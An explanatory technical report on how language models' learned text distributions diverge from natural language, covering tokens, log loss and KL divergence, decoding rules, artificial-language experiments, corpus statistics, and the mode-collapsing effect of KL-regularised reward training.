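# How language models' learned text distributions differ from natural language, and what this means for sampling and planning

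## How a language model assigns probabilities to text and samples from them

A language model is a computer system that assigns a probability to every word that might come next in a text. Developers train it on a very large body of human writing. To generate text, the system picks the next word at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models with further training.

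One question, about distributions, is how well the probabilities a language model has learned match human writing, and what happens to its output where they don't. Another, about planning, is whether a model, which writes one word or part of a word at a time and cannot revise what it has written, settles anything about the end of a sentence while it is still writing the beginning. Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026) connect the two questions in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, arguing that models look short-sighted because the prompts people write differ from the language the models have internalised.

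The natural-language distribution is an idealisation in which researchers treat human text as if someone had drawn it at random from a fixed distribution. Anyone can sample from it by collecting human writing, but nobody can look up the probability it gives to a particular sentence. The learned distribution is the set of probabilities that a trained model assigns to all possible texts. Anyone with access to these probabilities can easily look up the one for a particular sentence.

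### Tokens and the chain rule

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, each of which is a word or part of a word. In English, most tokens are close to whole words, but words in other languages are split into more tokens. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), gives a German example in which 12 words take up 27 tokens.

Most developers build a model's vocabulary, its list of tokens, by byte-pair encoding. The procedure starts from single characters and repeatedly replaces the most common pair of neighbouring symbols with a new symbol. *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026) gives the example of the string "abcababc". The most common pair is "ab", and writing it as "d" gives "dcddc". The most common pair is then "dc", and writing it as "e" gives "ede". These two steps shorten the string from eight symbols to three and add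 two entries to the vocabulary. For English, the same procedure turns roughly a hundred characters into a vocabulary on the order of 10,000 tokens.

A model gets from next-token probabilities to the probability of a whole text by the chain rule, which multiplies them:

p(text) = p(token 1) × p(token 2 | token 1) × p(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2) × …

The bar means "given". The last factor is the probability of a special end token, so the model also assigns a probability to stopping there. Jurafsky and Martin's running example starts with "So long and thanks for". Their illustrative model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 as the next word, and "the" a probability of 0.77 after "all". The probability of continuing with "all the" is therefore 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34.

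*Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (Blondel, Sander and colleagues, 2025) explains that every distribution over whole texts corresponds to exactly one set of next-token distributions, and vice versa, so writing a text's probability as a product of next-token probabilities loses no information. The probability of a given next token is the total probability of all texts that begin with the words so far plus that token, divided by the total probability of all texts that begin with the words so far. A correct next-token probability therefore already accounts for everything that could follow, so generating text one token at a time does not by itself rule out planning.

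Language models assign probabilities one token at a time because this takes far less computation than normalising over whole texts, and it can define the same distribution. A model that scored whole texts would have to add up the scores of all possible texts before it could turn any score into a probability. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) describes the usual solution, which is to normalise one token at a time, so that each sum runs over the vocabulary only. With a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens, there are 10^400 texts of 100 tokens, and no computer can add up that many terms. Normalising each token separately takes only 100 sums of 10,000 terms, which a computer can do easily.

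To generate text, the model applies the chain rule one token at a time. It computes probabilities for the next token, draws one at random, adds it to the context, and repeats. If every draw follows the model's probabilities exactly, the finished text is an exact sample from the learned distribution. At the first step, the context is just the prompt, which a person wrote. A few hundred tokens later, most of it may be self-generated context, meaning text that the model wrote.

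### Training on human text

Training differs from generation because the model predicts each token from the true preceding text, not from tokens it generated. Jurafsky and Martin call this teacher forcing, and they compare training to a guessing game that the mathematician Claude Shannon described around 1950. A player guesses the next letter of a hidden passage, is told the right answer if the guess is wrong, and continues from the correct text. In training, the model assigns probabilities to the next token at each position. The training procedure computes a penalty from the probability given to the token that actually came next, then adjusts the network slightly to make that token more probable.

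Blondel and colleagues point out that teacher forcing follows from the chain rule of probability rather than being a trick that engineers added. The probability a model gives to a human text is the product of the probabilities it gives to each token, conditioned on the earlier tokens of that same text.

There is a mismatch between how a language model is trained and how it is used. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) describes training as predicting only the next token after true text, whereas in use the model has to generate many tokens, each based on its own earlier output.

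### Log loss, entropy and KL divergence

The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the correct token. With base-2 logarithms, the penalty is measured in bits, so it is one bit for a token with probability 1/2 and ten bits for a token with probability 1/1,024. The average penalty over human text is the model's log loss, or cross-entropy.

The entropy of a distribution p is the mean of −log p(x) over samples x drawn from p. It measures how unpredictable the samples are even to someone who knows p. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit per toss.

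Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far a model q is from the true distribution p. It is the mean of log [p(x)/q(x)], with x drawn from p. It is never negative, and it is zero only when p and q are identical (Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida, 2025, *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts*). It is not symmetric, so swapping p and q usually gives a different number.

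The three quantities fit together in one line:

log loss = entropy of the true distribution + KL divergence

*Unraveling Syntax* (2025) states this identity for language models. The proof starts from the fact that, for any text x, −log q(x) equals −log p(x) plus log [p(x)/q(x)]. When we average over texts from p, the left side becomes the log loss and the right side becomes entropy plus KL divergence. Training cannot change the entropy of human writing, so lowering the log loss is the same as lowering the KL divergence.

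A developer can compute a model's log loss from a sample of human text and the model's own probabilities. But nobody knows p, the true distribution of human text, so the developer can't split the loss into the text's real unpredictability and the model's error. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) notes that the error part, KL divergence, can't be estimated in general, whereas log loss can be and is an upper bound on it. A log loss of 3 bits per token might consist of 2.9 bits of unpredictability and 0.1 of model error, or of 2.5 and 0.5.

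### A coin with a small error

Log loss is easy to split into entropy and KL divergence for a coin, because p is known. If a model gives heads a probability of 0.6 and the coin is fair, the loss is −log₂ 0.6 = 0.737 bits on heads and −log₂ 0.4 = 1.322 bits on tails. Each comes up half the time, so the average log loss is about 1.029 bits. The coin's entropy is 1 bit of this, and the KL divergence is the remaining 0.029 bits.

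That error is tiny by the usual measure, under 3 percent of the loss. But over 100 independent tosses it adds up to about 2.9 bits, and a sequence with 50 heads and 50 tails is nearly eight times as probable under the fair coin as under the model. Longer samples also make the two easier to tell apart. Suppose someone must guess whether a series of tosses came from the coin or the model, with each equally likely. The best possible guess is right 55 percent of the time after one toss and about 84 percent of the time after 100, when the coin will have produced around 50 heads and the model around 60.

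Cao and colleagues define the entropy of a model's generations as the average negative log probability that the model assigns to text it has generated. For the coin model, this entropy is 0.971 bits per toss, below the log loss of 1.029. The model is overconfident in their terms, because it assigns higher probability on average to its own output than to real tosses.

Unlike coin tosses, words in a text are not independent, but the errors still add up. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) includes the general rule that the KL divergence between two distributions over whole texts equals the sum, over all positions, of the expected KL divergence for the next token, with the preceding text drawn from the true distribution. If the average gap per token were the same as the coin's, about 0.029 bits, the total over a 1,000-token essay would be about 29 bits. Human essays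 would then be, on geometric average, several hundred million times more probable under the natural-language distribution than under the model.

Chen and colleagues warn that a model can have a modest loss per token while its KL divergence per text grows with length. For one simple class of models, they prove that no training method confined to that class can always avoid this. With n training examples of length H, there is always some true distribution for which the divergence is at least H/4n with a probability of at least one in four. They also prove that, even when the divergence is large, next-token training can still give good answers enough probability for repeated sampling to find them, however long the answers are.

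### Decoding rules

Sampling exactly from the learned distribution is only one way to generate text. A decoding rule is the procedure that uses the model's probabilities to pick each token, and five such rules are relevant to this report.

- **Plain sampling**, or ancestral sampling, draws each token with exactly the probability the model gives it.
- **Greedy decoding** always takes the most probable token, so the same context always produces the same text.
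- **Temperature** raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to one. A temperature T below 1 favours tokens that were already probable, T = 1 is plain sampling, and as T approaches 0 the rule turns into greedy decoding.
- **Top-k** keeps the k most probable tokens, discards the rest and rescales.
- **Top-p**, or nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. The number of tokens kept therefore varies from one position to the next.

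Jurafsky and Martin's example, with the vocabulary cut down to four words, shows the rules at work on the token after "So long and thanks for":

| Rule | all | the | your | that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Greedy decoding | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Top-k, k = 2 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0 | 0 |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0 |

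People use these rules because a real vocabulary has thousands of improbable tokens, which together have enough probability that plain sampling picks odd ones fairly often. Every row except the first shows a different distribution from the one the model learned, so when generated text departs from human writing, the cause may be the decoding rule rather than the model.

### Base models and post-trained models

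The model described so far is a base model, trained only to predict text. The assistants most people use have also had post-training. Jurafsky and Martin divide post-training into instruction tuning, in which the model learns from examples of requests and good responses, preference alignment, in which it learns to produce whichever of two responses a judge preferred, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. In reinforcement learning, developers commonly train the model to maximise a reward minus a penalty for its KL divergence from an earlier version of itself.

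A post-trained model is no longer trained to match human text in general, and some of its difference from natural language is intentional. In a base model, any such difference is an error. Cao and colleagues mainly study base models because they are interested in how well models capture human text.

### Layers and hidden states

Answering questions about planning requires looking inside the network. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers, from 12 to 96 or more according to Jurafsky and Martin. At every token position, each layer produces a list of numbers called the hidden state, which had 512 entries in the original transformer. The hidden state initially represents only the token at that position. Each layer then adds information, some from its own computation and some drawn from earlier positions by a mechanism called attention. No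 information flows from later positions to earlier ones. After the final layer, the network converts the last position's hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities.

The random draw happens outside the network, after the network has computed the probabilities. A hidden state can therefore carry information about which words are likely later in the text, but not the outcome of a draw that has not happened yet. Hidden states at earlier positions do not change when new tokens are added. If a model prepares a rhyme or an answer several words ahead, that preparation must be in those stored states, which later positions can access through attention, or in the words already written.

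## How a learned distribution can differ from natural language, and how the difference is measured

Researchers can't look up the true probabilities of natural language, so they compare a model with a corpus, which is a large collection of texts. A corpus is one sample from many writers, and texts from other websites or another decade would have made a different one. In *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) describe human dialogue as a mixture. You sample from it by first drawing a speaker with particular beliefs, feelings and goals from everyone who might be speaking, and then drawing what that speaker would write. On this view, the distribution of English is an average over people, and no single person writes from it.

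Wagner and Abend (2025), in *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?*, admit that treating the natural-language distribution as fixed is probably an oversimplification, because language keeps changing. The assumption is hard to drop, since a model's distribution can only be wrong relative to a true one. But a measured difference between a model and a corpus may partly reflect differences between that corpus and the model's training data.

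### Text, events and best answers

Wagner and Abend distinguish three distributions that people might want a model's probabilities to match. The completion distribution is how often each continuation follows a given text in human writing. The event distribution is how often each outcome happens in the world. The response distribution is how often a model should give each answer if the aim is to answer well.

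Their example is a biased coin that lands heads 70 percent of the time. People are slightly more inclined to write about heads, so 80 percent of written reports of its tosses say "heads". A model that matches text should continue "The coin landed on" with "heads" with a probability of 0.8. A model that reports on the world should give heads a probability of 0.7. A model that predicts an unseen toss and is scored only on accuracy should answer "heads" with a probability of 1. Always answering "heads" is right 70 percent of the time, while randomly answering "heads" with a probability of 0.7 is right only 58 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

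Text doesn't always match events, because writers don't always see what happened or report it faithfully. People seldom mention that a banana is yellow, and Wagner and Abend cite earlier work in which models tended to describe bananas as green. Those models may have reflected the text accurately while being wrong about the colour of bananas. Text can also be a poor guide to the best answer. Wagner and Abend cite a 2022 survey in which about 10 percent of American adults believed the Earth is flat, so a model that copied what people say would argue for a flat Earth in about one conversation in ten.

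The same distinction affects how researchers test models. After "The keys to the cabinet", a base model should give "are" a probability equal to how often it follows those words in text. If someone instead asks the model which word is most likely to come next, it should answer "are" with probability 1, provided "are" is the most common continuation. Wagner and Abend argue that earlier researchers were wrong to treat a gap between these two probabilities as a defect.

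Developers train a base model on human text with log loss, so the completion distribution is the fair standard for it. That distribution is hard to get from people. In a cloze test, people read an unfinished sentence and type the next word. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (Jacobs and Grobol, 2026) used 3,085 sentence openings, each with at least 100 human answers, to compare people with open base models from the Pythia family. The largest model tested had 2.8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The best-fitting model gave a probability of only about 0.25 to words that 75 percent of people typed. The comparison used only the first token of each answer, which if anything raised the model's probabilities, since a word's first token is at least as probable as the whole word. Larger models agreed better with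 people.

Jacobs and Grobol see this as miscalibration. It could also reflect a difference in target, because a person in a cloze test may type the most obvious word rather than the word they would write in their own text. Also, 100 answers are too few to distinguish a word with a probability of one in a thousand from a word with a probability of one in a hundred thousand. Nair and Oh (2026), in *Clozing the Gap*, give this low resolution as one reason model probabilities predict reading effort better than cloze data do. Another reason is that models assign accurate probabilities to uncommon words.

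### If the true distribution were available

How a language model compares with a person depends heavily on how they are scored, even with perfect information about the true distribution. Language models predict the next token of web text better than people do. But suppose a person and a model each write an article, and we score both using a table of the true probability of every article that people might post on the internet. The person may well win, because the model's article may contradict itself in a way that no human writer would, which would give it almost no probability.

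A toy case has only three possible articles, A, B and C. People write A and B half the time each, and nobody writes C. One writer writes only A. A model writes A and B 45 percent of the time each, and C 10 percent of the time.

- **Log loss on human articles.** The model's loss is −log₂ 0.45, or 1.15 bits, close to the minimum of 1 bit. The writer's own distribution gives B a probability of zero, so the writer's loss is infinite.
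- **True probability of what each one writes.** Everything the writer produces has a probability of one half. One in ten of the model's articles has a probability of zero.

Each model beats the other completely on one of two scores. Log loss penalises a model for giving little probability to texts that people write, while the other score penalises it for producing texts that people don't write. The two scores correspond to the two directions of KL divergence.

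People can hardly lose the contest if the true distribution just means whatever people write, and a writer who produced the same typical article forever would get an excellent score. The contest is also impractical because the table of true probabilities doesn't exist. Counts from a real corpus can't replace it, because a new article has a count of zero whether a person or a model wrote it. Another language model's probabilities are a biased substitute, since that model may be just as insensitive to contradictions between distant paragraphs. Researchers can instead ask a judge to tell human articles from generated ones. If the judge succeeds, there is a real difference, but the judge may also miss differences that exist.

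### Sentences nobody has written before

Some error seems unavoidable, for a reason set out in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling* (LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell, 2022). People constantly write sentences that nobody has written before. Each is extremely improbable, but there are so many that together they account for much of the language's probability. One of the paper's examples is a sentence about a pond in a park filled to the brim with Diet Coke, and another is a jumble of words and broken words. Probably neither had appeared in English before, so both have a count of zero in a corpus, yet almost everyone would agree that the pond sentence is far more probable.

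The Good–Turing estimate is a standard formula for measuring this novelty. After N items have been collected, the chance that the next one is new is roughly the number of items that have appeared exactly once, divided by N. This works because an item removed at random from the collection is missing from the rest only if it appeared once, so the share of such items indicates how often the next draw will be new.

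The sentence "the cat sat on the mat and the dog sat by the door" has 13 words, of which seven appear once, so the estimated chance that the next word is new is 7/13, or 54 percent. It also has 12 pairs of neighbouring words, each of which appears once, so the estimate for pairs is 100 percent. The formula is meant for far larger samples, but longer sequences are generally more likely to be new. LeBrun and colleagues applied the formula to OpenWebText, a corpus of web pages. For sequences of three words or more, the chance of drawing a new one was still substantial after 10 million draws.

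A model therefore can't learn the probabilities of most sentences by counting how often they occur in its training data. It has to infer them from the pieces that a new sentence shares with old ones, and the accuracy of its estimates depends on whether it generalises in a way that matches the patterns of the language. Some error is likely with any realistic amount of data, but this reasoning doesn't establish how large the error is or which sentences it affects.

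### An artificial language with known probabilities

To measure the error, LeBrun and colleagues built a language whose probabilities they could look up.

1. They trained a GPT-2-medium model, a design that OpenAI published in 2019, from scratch on 1.5 million sentences of web text. Samples from this model at temperature 0.85 served as the artificial language. The samples look roughly like English, and the model gives the exact probability of each.
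2. They drew 1 million sequences from the artificial language and trained new models on them. These were GPT-2 models and an LSTM, an older kind of network.
3. They drew another 500,000 sequences as a test. For each one, they took the log probability under the new model and subtracted the true log probability. A result of zero means that the new model is exactly right, and a negative result means that it underestimates the sequence.

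The new models underestimated the probability of most test sequences, especially the rarer ones. GPT-2-medium's error on its training sequences fell to about zero after roughly five passes through the data, for rare and common sequences alike, but its error on the test sequences never fell that far. The network could evidently represent the right probabilities, but it didn't generalize correctly to new sentences.

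Part of this result was certain in advance, because every imperfect model underestimates the probability of genuine text on average. The average error over genuine sequences is minus the KL divergence, which is positive for any imperfect model. The experiment also shows which sequences the model underestimates most, how the error changes with more data, and where the missing probability goes.

To see the effect of more data, the researchers trained models on 60 fresh batches of 500,000 sequences, or 30 million in all. The error shrank at first, then levelled off above zero. The error also grew more than proportionally with sequence length, so small token errors adding up at a constant rate can't fully explain it.

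Probabilities must sum to one, so a model that underestimates some sequences has to overestimate others. LeBrun and colleagues found no overestimation among common sentences. They then corrupted each test sequence up to 30 times, each time swapping, deleting, inserting or replacing a token, which gave them 15 million damaged sequences. The model gave slightly damaged sequences about the right probability. It overestimated badly damaged sequences and random strings of tokens, so the missing probability had gone to text that the artificial language would almost never produce.

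It is uncertain how far this carries over to natural language. The experiment may understate the problem. The task was made easier by giving the GPT-2 models the same design as the language they were learning. The error was also worse for artificial languages with lower entropy, and the researchers think natural language probably has more structure than theirs. On the other hand, 30 million sentences is tiny by current standards, so a curve that flattens within that range is weak evidence about models trained on trillions of tokens. GPT-2 models that had already trained on a much larger body of real text also underestimated rare sequences after further training on the artificial language.

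### Why average log loss hides these errors

Developers usually judge a base model by its log loss or by perplexity, which is the same measure on a different scale. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally probable tokens. In the experiment by LeBrun and colleagues, GPT-2-medium's perplexity on the artificial language fell from 25.4 with 1 million training sequences to 21.6 with 30 million. The model improved overall but still fit rare sentences much worse than common ones, a difference that perplexity doesn't show.

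Log loss also measures only the probability a model gives to genuine text. Probability given to nonsense raises the loss only by leaving less for sensible text, and the increase can be tiny. Suppose a model is perfect except that at each position it gives 1 percent of its probability to tokens that make no sense there. Each sensible token then has 99 percent of the probability it should have, which raises the loss by −log₂ 0.99, or about 0.015 bits per token. If the loss is 3 bits per token, that is an increase of half a percent. But in 100 tokens of plain sampling, the chance of drawing at least one senseless token is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent.

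Nobody knows how much of the loss is error, because the entropy of English is uncertain. Shannon's guessing games suggested that the entropy per character stops falling after about 100 characters of context. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, 2025) reports that estimates made with language models often keep falling up to at least 10,000 characters. Better models may lower the estimate further.

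### Number words

In *Are Language Models Any Good at Density Modeling?*, Ranga, Bedampeta and colleagues (2026) also used a language with known probabilities, but a much simpler one, which let them see why a model fails. Its only texts are the numbers from zero to two million written out in English, such as "one hundred and nine". They assigned each number a probability by a formula, sampled a training set a tenth the size of the language, and trained a small GPT-2-like model with 6.3 million parameters. They then estimated the KL divergence between the true distribution and the model's, early in training and at the end.

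| Distribution over the numbers | Divergence at first | Divergence at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform (all equally probable) | 0.228 | 0.004 |
| Linear (larger numbers more probable) | 0.387 | 0.029 |
| Wave that repeats every 10 numbers | 0.427 | 0.007 |
| Wave that repeats every 3 numbers | 0.688 | 0.732 |
| Binomial (nearly all near one million) | 82.1 | 24.9 |

The model did well on most of these even though it had never seen most of the numbers, so a model doesn't necessarily get a sentence's probability wrong just because the sentence is new. When the wave repeats every 10 numbers, the last word is enough to tell where a number falls in the cycle. For example, "one hundred and twelve" and "one hundred and thirty two" both end in a word for a number whose last digit is 2. The model failed completely on a wave that repeats every 3 numbers, giving every number about the same probability.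 Nothing in the wording helps there, and the model would have to work out the remainder after division by 3, for instance by adding up all the digits.

The high figure for the binomial distribution, 24.9, is harder to interpret. Ranga and colleagues attribute it to KL divergence's sensitivity to probabilities near zero, and note that the plotted curves match closely. Their estimate is half the average squared difference in log probability, which is close to the KL divergence only when the two distributions are similar, so the figure is best read as a sign of some very large individual errors.

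The divisibility failure comes from one very small model, and larger models can do arithmetic. But the failure suggests that, in natural language, a model is more likely to assign a sentence the wrong probability when that probability depends on working something out, such as whether the dates in a biography are consistent, than when it depends on familiar wording.

The study also found that about half a percent of the numbers the model generated were malformed, like "three hundred one thousand and forty". More training didn't remove these mistakes entirely, and training on a larger share of the language made little difference. This fits the finding of LeBrun and colleagues that some probability always goes to ill-formed text. The model also gave too much probability to short numbers that often appear inside longer ones, and overestimated "one" the most.

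The chain rule helps explain the error with "one". About 1.1 million numbers in this language begin with the word "one", as in "one million and six", but only the number "one" ends there. The correct probability of the end token after an opening "one" is therefore about one in 1.1 million. Numbers often end in "one" when the word comes later, and a model that generalizes even slightly from those cases will make the end token far too probable after an opening "one". If the model gave it a probability of one in 100,000, the number "one" would be eleven times as probable as it should be. An error that small in a single next-token probability has no visible effect on the average loss.

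### Word frequencies, vocabulary and length

The true probabilities of real text are unknown, but researchers can check whether generated text has the same overall statistics as human text. In *Language Model Evaluation Beyond Perplexity*, Meister and Cotterell (2021) trained several models on English Wikipedia, generated a million texts from each, and compared them with a million human texts held back from training. The models included a transformer, an LSTM and a trigram model, which generates each word based only on the two words before it.

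Some of the statistics they checked follow well-known laws. By Zipf's law, a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank, so the tenth most common word appears about a tenth as often as the most common one. By Heaps' law, the number of different words in a text grows more and more slowly as the text gets longer. Other statistics, such as text length, follow no such law, so the researchers compared the two sets directly. The table gives the distance from human text under plain sampling, where 0 means identical distributions and 1 is the largest possible difference.

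| Statistic | Transformer | LSTM | Trigram |
|---|---|---|---|
| How frequency falls with rank | 0.004 | 0.016 | 0.005 |
| How often each particular word appears | 0.007 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| Length of text | 0.031 | 0.014 | 0.093 |
| Share of function words such as "that" | 0.023 | 0.008 | 0.126 |
| Share of numbers and punctuation | 0.081 | 0.037 | 0.044 |

Most of these distances are small, but that is weak evidence that a model writes good text. The trigram model writes poor text and still matches word frequencies about as well as the transformer. The LSTM comes closer to human text than the transformer on four of the five statistics, although its perplexity is much higher (49 against 24). A model that predicts text better can therefore still match these statistics less closely.

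Agreement with Zipf's law itself is even weaker evidence. Human Wikipedia text was at a distance of about 0.15 from an ideal Zipf curve. The closest fit came from the trigram model under beam sampling, which extends several candidate texts at once and keeps the most probable, and Meister and Cotterell judged that text to be the worst in the study. *Random Text, Zipf's Law, Critical Length, and Implications for Large Language Models (2025)* explains why text can fit the law without any grammar or meaning. If letters and spaces appear at random, the number of possible words grows exponentially with length while the probability of each one shrinks exponentially, and together these produce a Zipf-like curve.

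Vocabulary growth was harder for the models to match, and all of them drifted further from human text as their texts got longer. The transformers matched human text best overall, but in long texts they introduced noticeably fewer new words than human text does. Meister and Cotterell connect this with the tendency of such models to repeat themselves. The decoding rule also affected the results. Top-p sampling brought the transformers' vocabulary growth closer to human text than plain sampling did, but it increased the transformer's distance on word rank and frequency from 0.004 to 0.029. Beam sampling raised the neural models' distance in text length to about 0.5.

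### Measurements on larger base models

Both older studies used models that are very small by today's standards. More recent studies have measured larger base models on real text, but they can't measure the error on individual sentences, which is possible with artificial languages.

Such measurements are easy to misread if the decoding rule varies. *GRAFT (2026)* found that the share of rare words in text from a single GPT-2 model ranged from zero to 1.27 times the human share, depending only on the decoding rule. It also warns against a common automatic score, the probability that GPT-2 gives to another model's output, because rare words have low probability and text that avoids them scores better. Post-training can also make the measurements misleading. *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models? (2025)* found that machine text had a flatter frequency curve for common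 words than human text in eight of nine datasets, but its checks across models used chat and instruction-tuned models at temperature 0.2. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs (2026)* found that post-trained models' text was further from human text than base models' text when both continued the same human openings.

Plain sampling from a large base model now produces text that is, on average, about as predictable as human text. *A Tale of Two Structures* (Alabdulmohsin and Steiner, 2025) used a scoring model to measure the predictability of articles generated by Gemini 1.0 Pro, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2B. At temperature 1, the average was similar to that of human articles for the two larger base models, but not for Gemma-2B, the smallest.

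Kang and colleagues found much the same in dialogue. They had base models of up to 24 billion parameters write the next human turn in conversations from Reddit, from chatbot logs, and from people arranging bookings and trips. The models' log loss on the real turns was nearly equal to the entropy of their own generations.

We would expect this near equality if the model had learned the right distribution, but it doesn't prove that the model has. Suppose a coin lands heads 70 percent of the time and a model assigns probability one half to heads and to tails. The model's log loss on real tosses and the entropy of its own tosses are both exactly 1 bit, even though its probabilities are wrong. The dialogue result also concerns single turns, and the two values can diverge when a model continues its own text for much longer.

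Kang and colleagues therefore added MAUVE, an existing measure that compares the texts themselves. It converts each text into a list of numbers representing its content, groups similar texts into clusters, and compares how often human and generated texts fall into each cluster. A score of 1 means the test detects no difference between the two sets. Base models scored between 0.95 and 0.97 on the three corpora tested. A high score rules out large gaps in the content of the models' text, but the clusters are too coarse to reveal small errors in the probability of a particular sentence.

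Differences remain in how the parts of a text relate to each other. Alabdulmohsin and Steiner used the scoring model to compute how surprising each token in an article was, then measured how strongly surprise in one part of the text depends on surprise much earlier. On their scale, 0.5 means no dependence, values near 1 mean text that repeats itself, and human text is at about 0.65. Articles from base models scored higher than human articles. They were also less self-similar, meaning their patterns of surprising and predictable stretches were less alike at small and large scales. Larger models came closer to human text on both measures. Alabdulmohsin and Steiner cut the articles to 400 tokens, which is short for measuring long-range dependence, but they did this to human and generated articles alike.

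The order of moves in a conversation shows a similar pattern, though the evidence is weaker. Kang and colleagues labelled each turn by its function, such as requesting or giving information, and compared sequences of these labels on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. For the 24-billion-parameter base model, the divergence from human dialogue was 0.18 for single turns and 0.33 for sequences of three. Some of this divergence is probably an artefact of the method. A program labelled the generated turns, while the human turns had existing annotations. Also, when the sample is limited, longer sequences look more different even if the underlying distributions are the same.

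Models also differ in how closely their style matches human writing. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts (2025)* scored texts on six dimensions of style and found that the base version of Llama 3.1 came closest to a human corpus overall. An older OpenAI base model, davinci-002, differed significantly from the corpus on three of the six dimensions.

At least one difference does not appear to shrink as models grow. *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap (2026)* compared conversational replies with the turn just before them and found that base models reused more of the previous turn's vocabulary than people did. On the study's similarity measure, the gap was 0.060 for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, 0.054 for one with 8 billion and 0.061 for one with 70 billion.

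## How post-training changes the distribution

Post-training aims to make a model give good responses, not to match human text. When someone asks a question on a forum, the next post may be an answer, a joke or an insult. A base model should give each of these the probability it has in human text, while an assistant should answer the question. In Wagner and Abend's terms, post-training moves the target from the completion distribution to the response distribution, so some of the resulting difference from natural language is intended. Other differences, such as overuse of the word "tapestry", are probably side effects.

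### What reward training does to probabilities

The score that developers commonly maximise in reinforcement learning is:

average reward − β × KL divergence of the new model from the original

The reward is a number that rates each response, and β is the penalty weight, which sets how strongly the training discourages departures from the original model. One distribution gets the highest possible score:

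new probability = original probability × exp(reward/β) ÷ Z

Z is the total of the numerators over all possible responses, so dividing by it makes the probabilities sum to one. Blondel and colleagues give this result, as does *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025).

To see why the formula holds, let p be the original distribution, p* the distribution in the formula, and q any candidate for the new model. Taking logarithms of the formula gives the reward as β log(p*/p) + β log Z. The penalty is β times the mean of log(q/p) over responses drawn from q. Subtracting this penalty from the average reward cancels p and leaves β log Z − β KL(q, p*). The first term doesn't depend on q, and the KL divergence is zero when q equals p* and positive otherwise, so p* gets the highest score.

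Suppose the original model gives two answers a probability of 0.5 each, their rewards are 2 and 0, and β is 1. The formula multiplies the better answer's probability by e², or 7.39, and the other answer's by 1. After rescaling, the better answer has a probability of 7.39/8.39, or about 0.88, and the other has about 0.12. The table compares this result with two alternatives, using natural logarithms for the divergence.

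| Probabilities of the two answers | Average reward | KL divergence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 (no change) | 2 × 0.5 = 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.88 and 0.12 (the formula) | 1.76 | 0.33 | 1.43 |
| 1 and 0 (always the better answer) | 2.00 | 0.69 | 1.31 |

The penalty weight β has a large effect because the reward difference is divided by it and then exponentiated. GX-Chen and colleagues calculate that with β = 0.001, which they describe as a common value, a reward advantage of 0.1 makes one of two initially equally likely answers about 10^43 times as probable as the other. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the ideal result never reduces a possible response's probability to zero, and presents this as protection against collapse onto a few responses. But a response with a probability of 10^−43 will never appear in practice. *Expected Return Causes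 Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure to collapse to the goal of maximising average reward, which the KL penalty only counteracts. Without the penalty, always giving the best answer earns the highest average reward, even if that answer is only slightly better than the others.

If two answers have the same reward, the formula multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, so the ratio between them doesn't change. A correct proof that was 15 times as probable as another correct proof remains 15 times as probable, whatever the value of β. GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that low diversity can be the correct solution to the training problem, even with unlimited computing power. They also show that developers can make all good answers equally probable by raising the rewards of the rarer ones by the right amount.

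Real training only approximates the formula. The formula also doesn't cover instruction tuning, which has no rewards.

### Does acting well require predicting badly?

*Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared base models from the Llama 2 and OLMo families with versions that had gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward reflects human preferences between responses. The post-trained versions had higher perplexity on all nine collections of text tested, including chat data much like the data used in post-training. Further training on each collection did not close the gap.

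Post-training also made the models worse at ranking words, so overconfidence alone does not explain the rise in perplexity. Li and colleagues counted how many wrong words each model ranked above the correct last word of a story passage. After post-training, the average rose from 7.6 to 10.0 for the Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters and from 6.2 to 8.6 for the one with 70 billion.

On their own text, the post-trained models gave the most probable token an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well below 0.7 for base models. Post-training raised the log loss on human text while lowering the entropy of generations, which worsens entropy calibration.

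Li and colleagues also sampled 100 responses to each of 80 prompts. They adjusted top-p so that the base and post-trained models used a similar variety of short phrases. Even so, the post-trained models repeated long passages across separate responses to the same prompt. On average, the most common sequence of ten tokens appeared in 60 percent of the responses. They call these passages anchor spans and compare them to the bullet points of an outline, with freer text in between.

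One argument is that an agent with limited capacity has to give up some predictive ability to act well. To write hundreds of tokens towards a goal, a model must be able to predict roughly what it will write later, which is easier if it keeps to a few familiar continuations. But to predict other people's text, it must assign probability to every plausible continuation.

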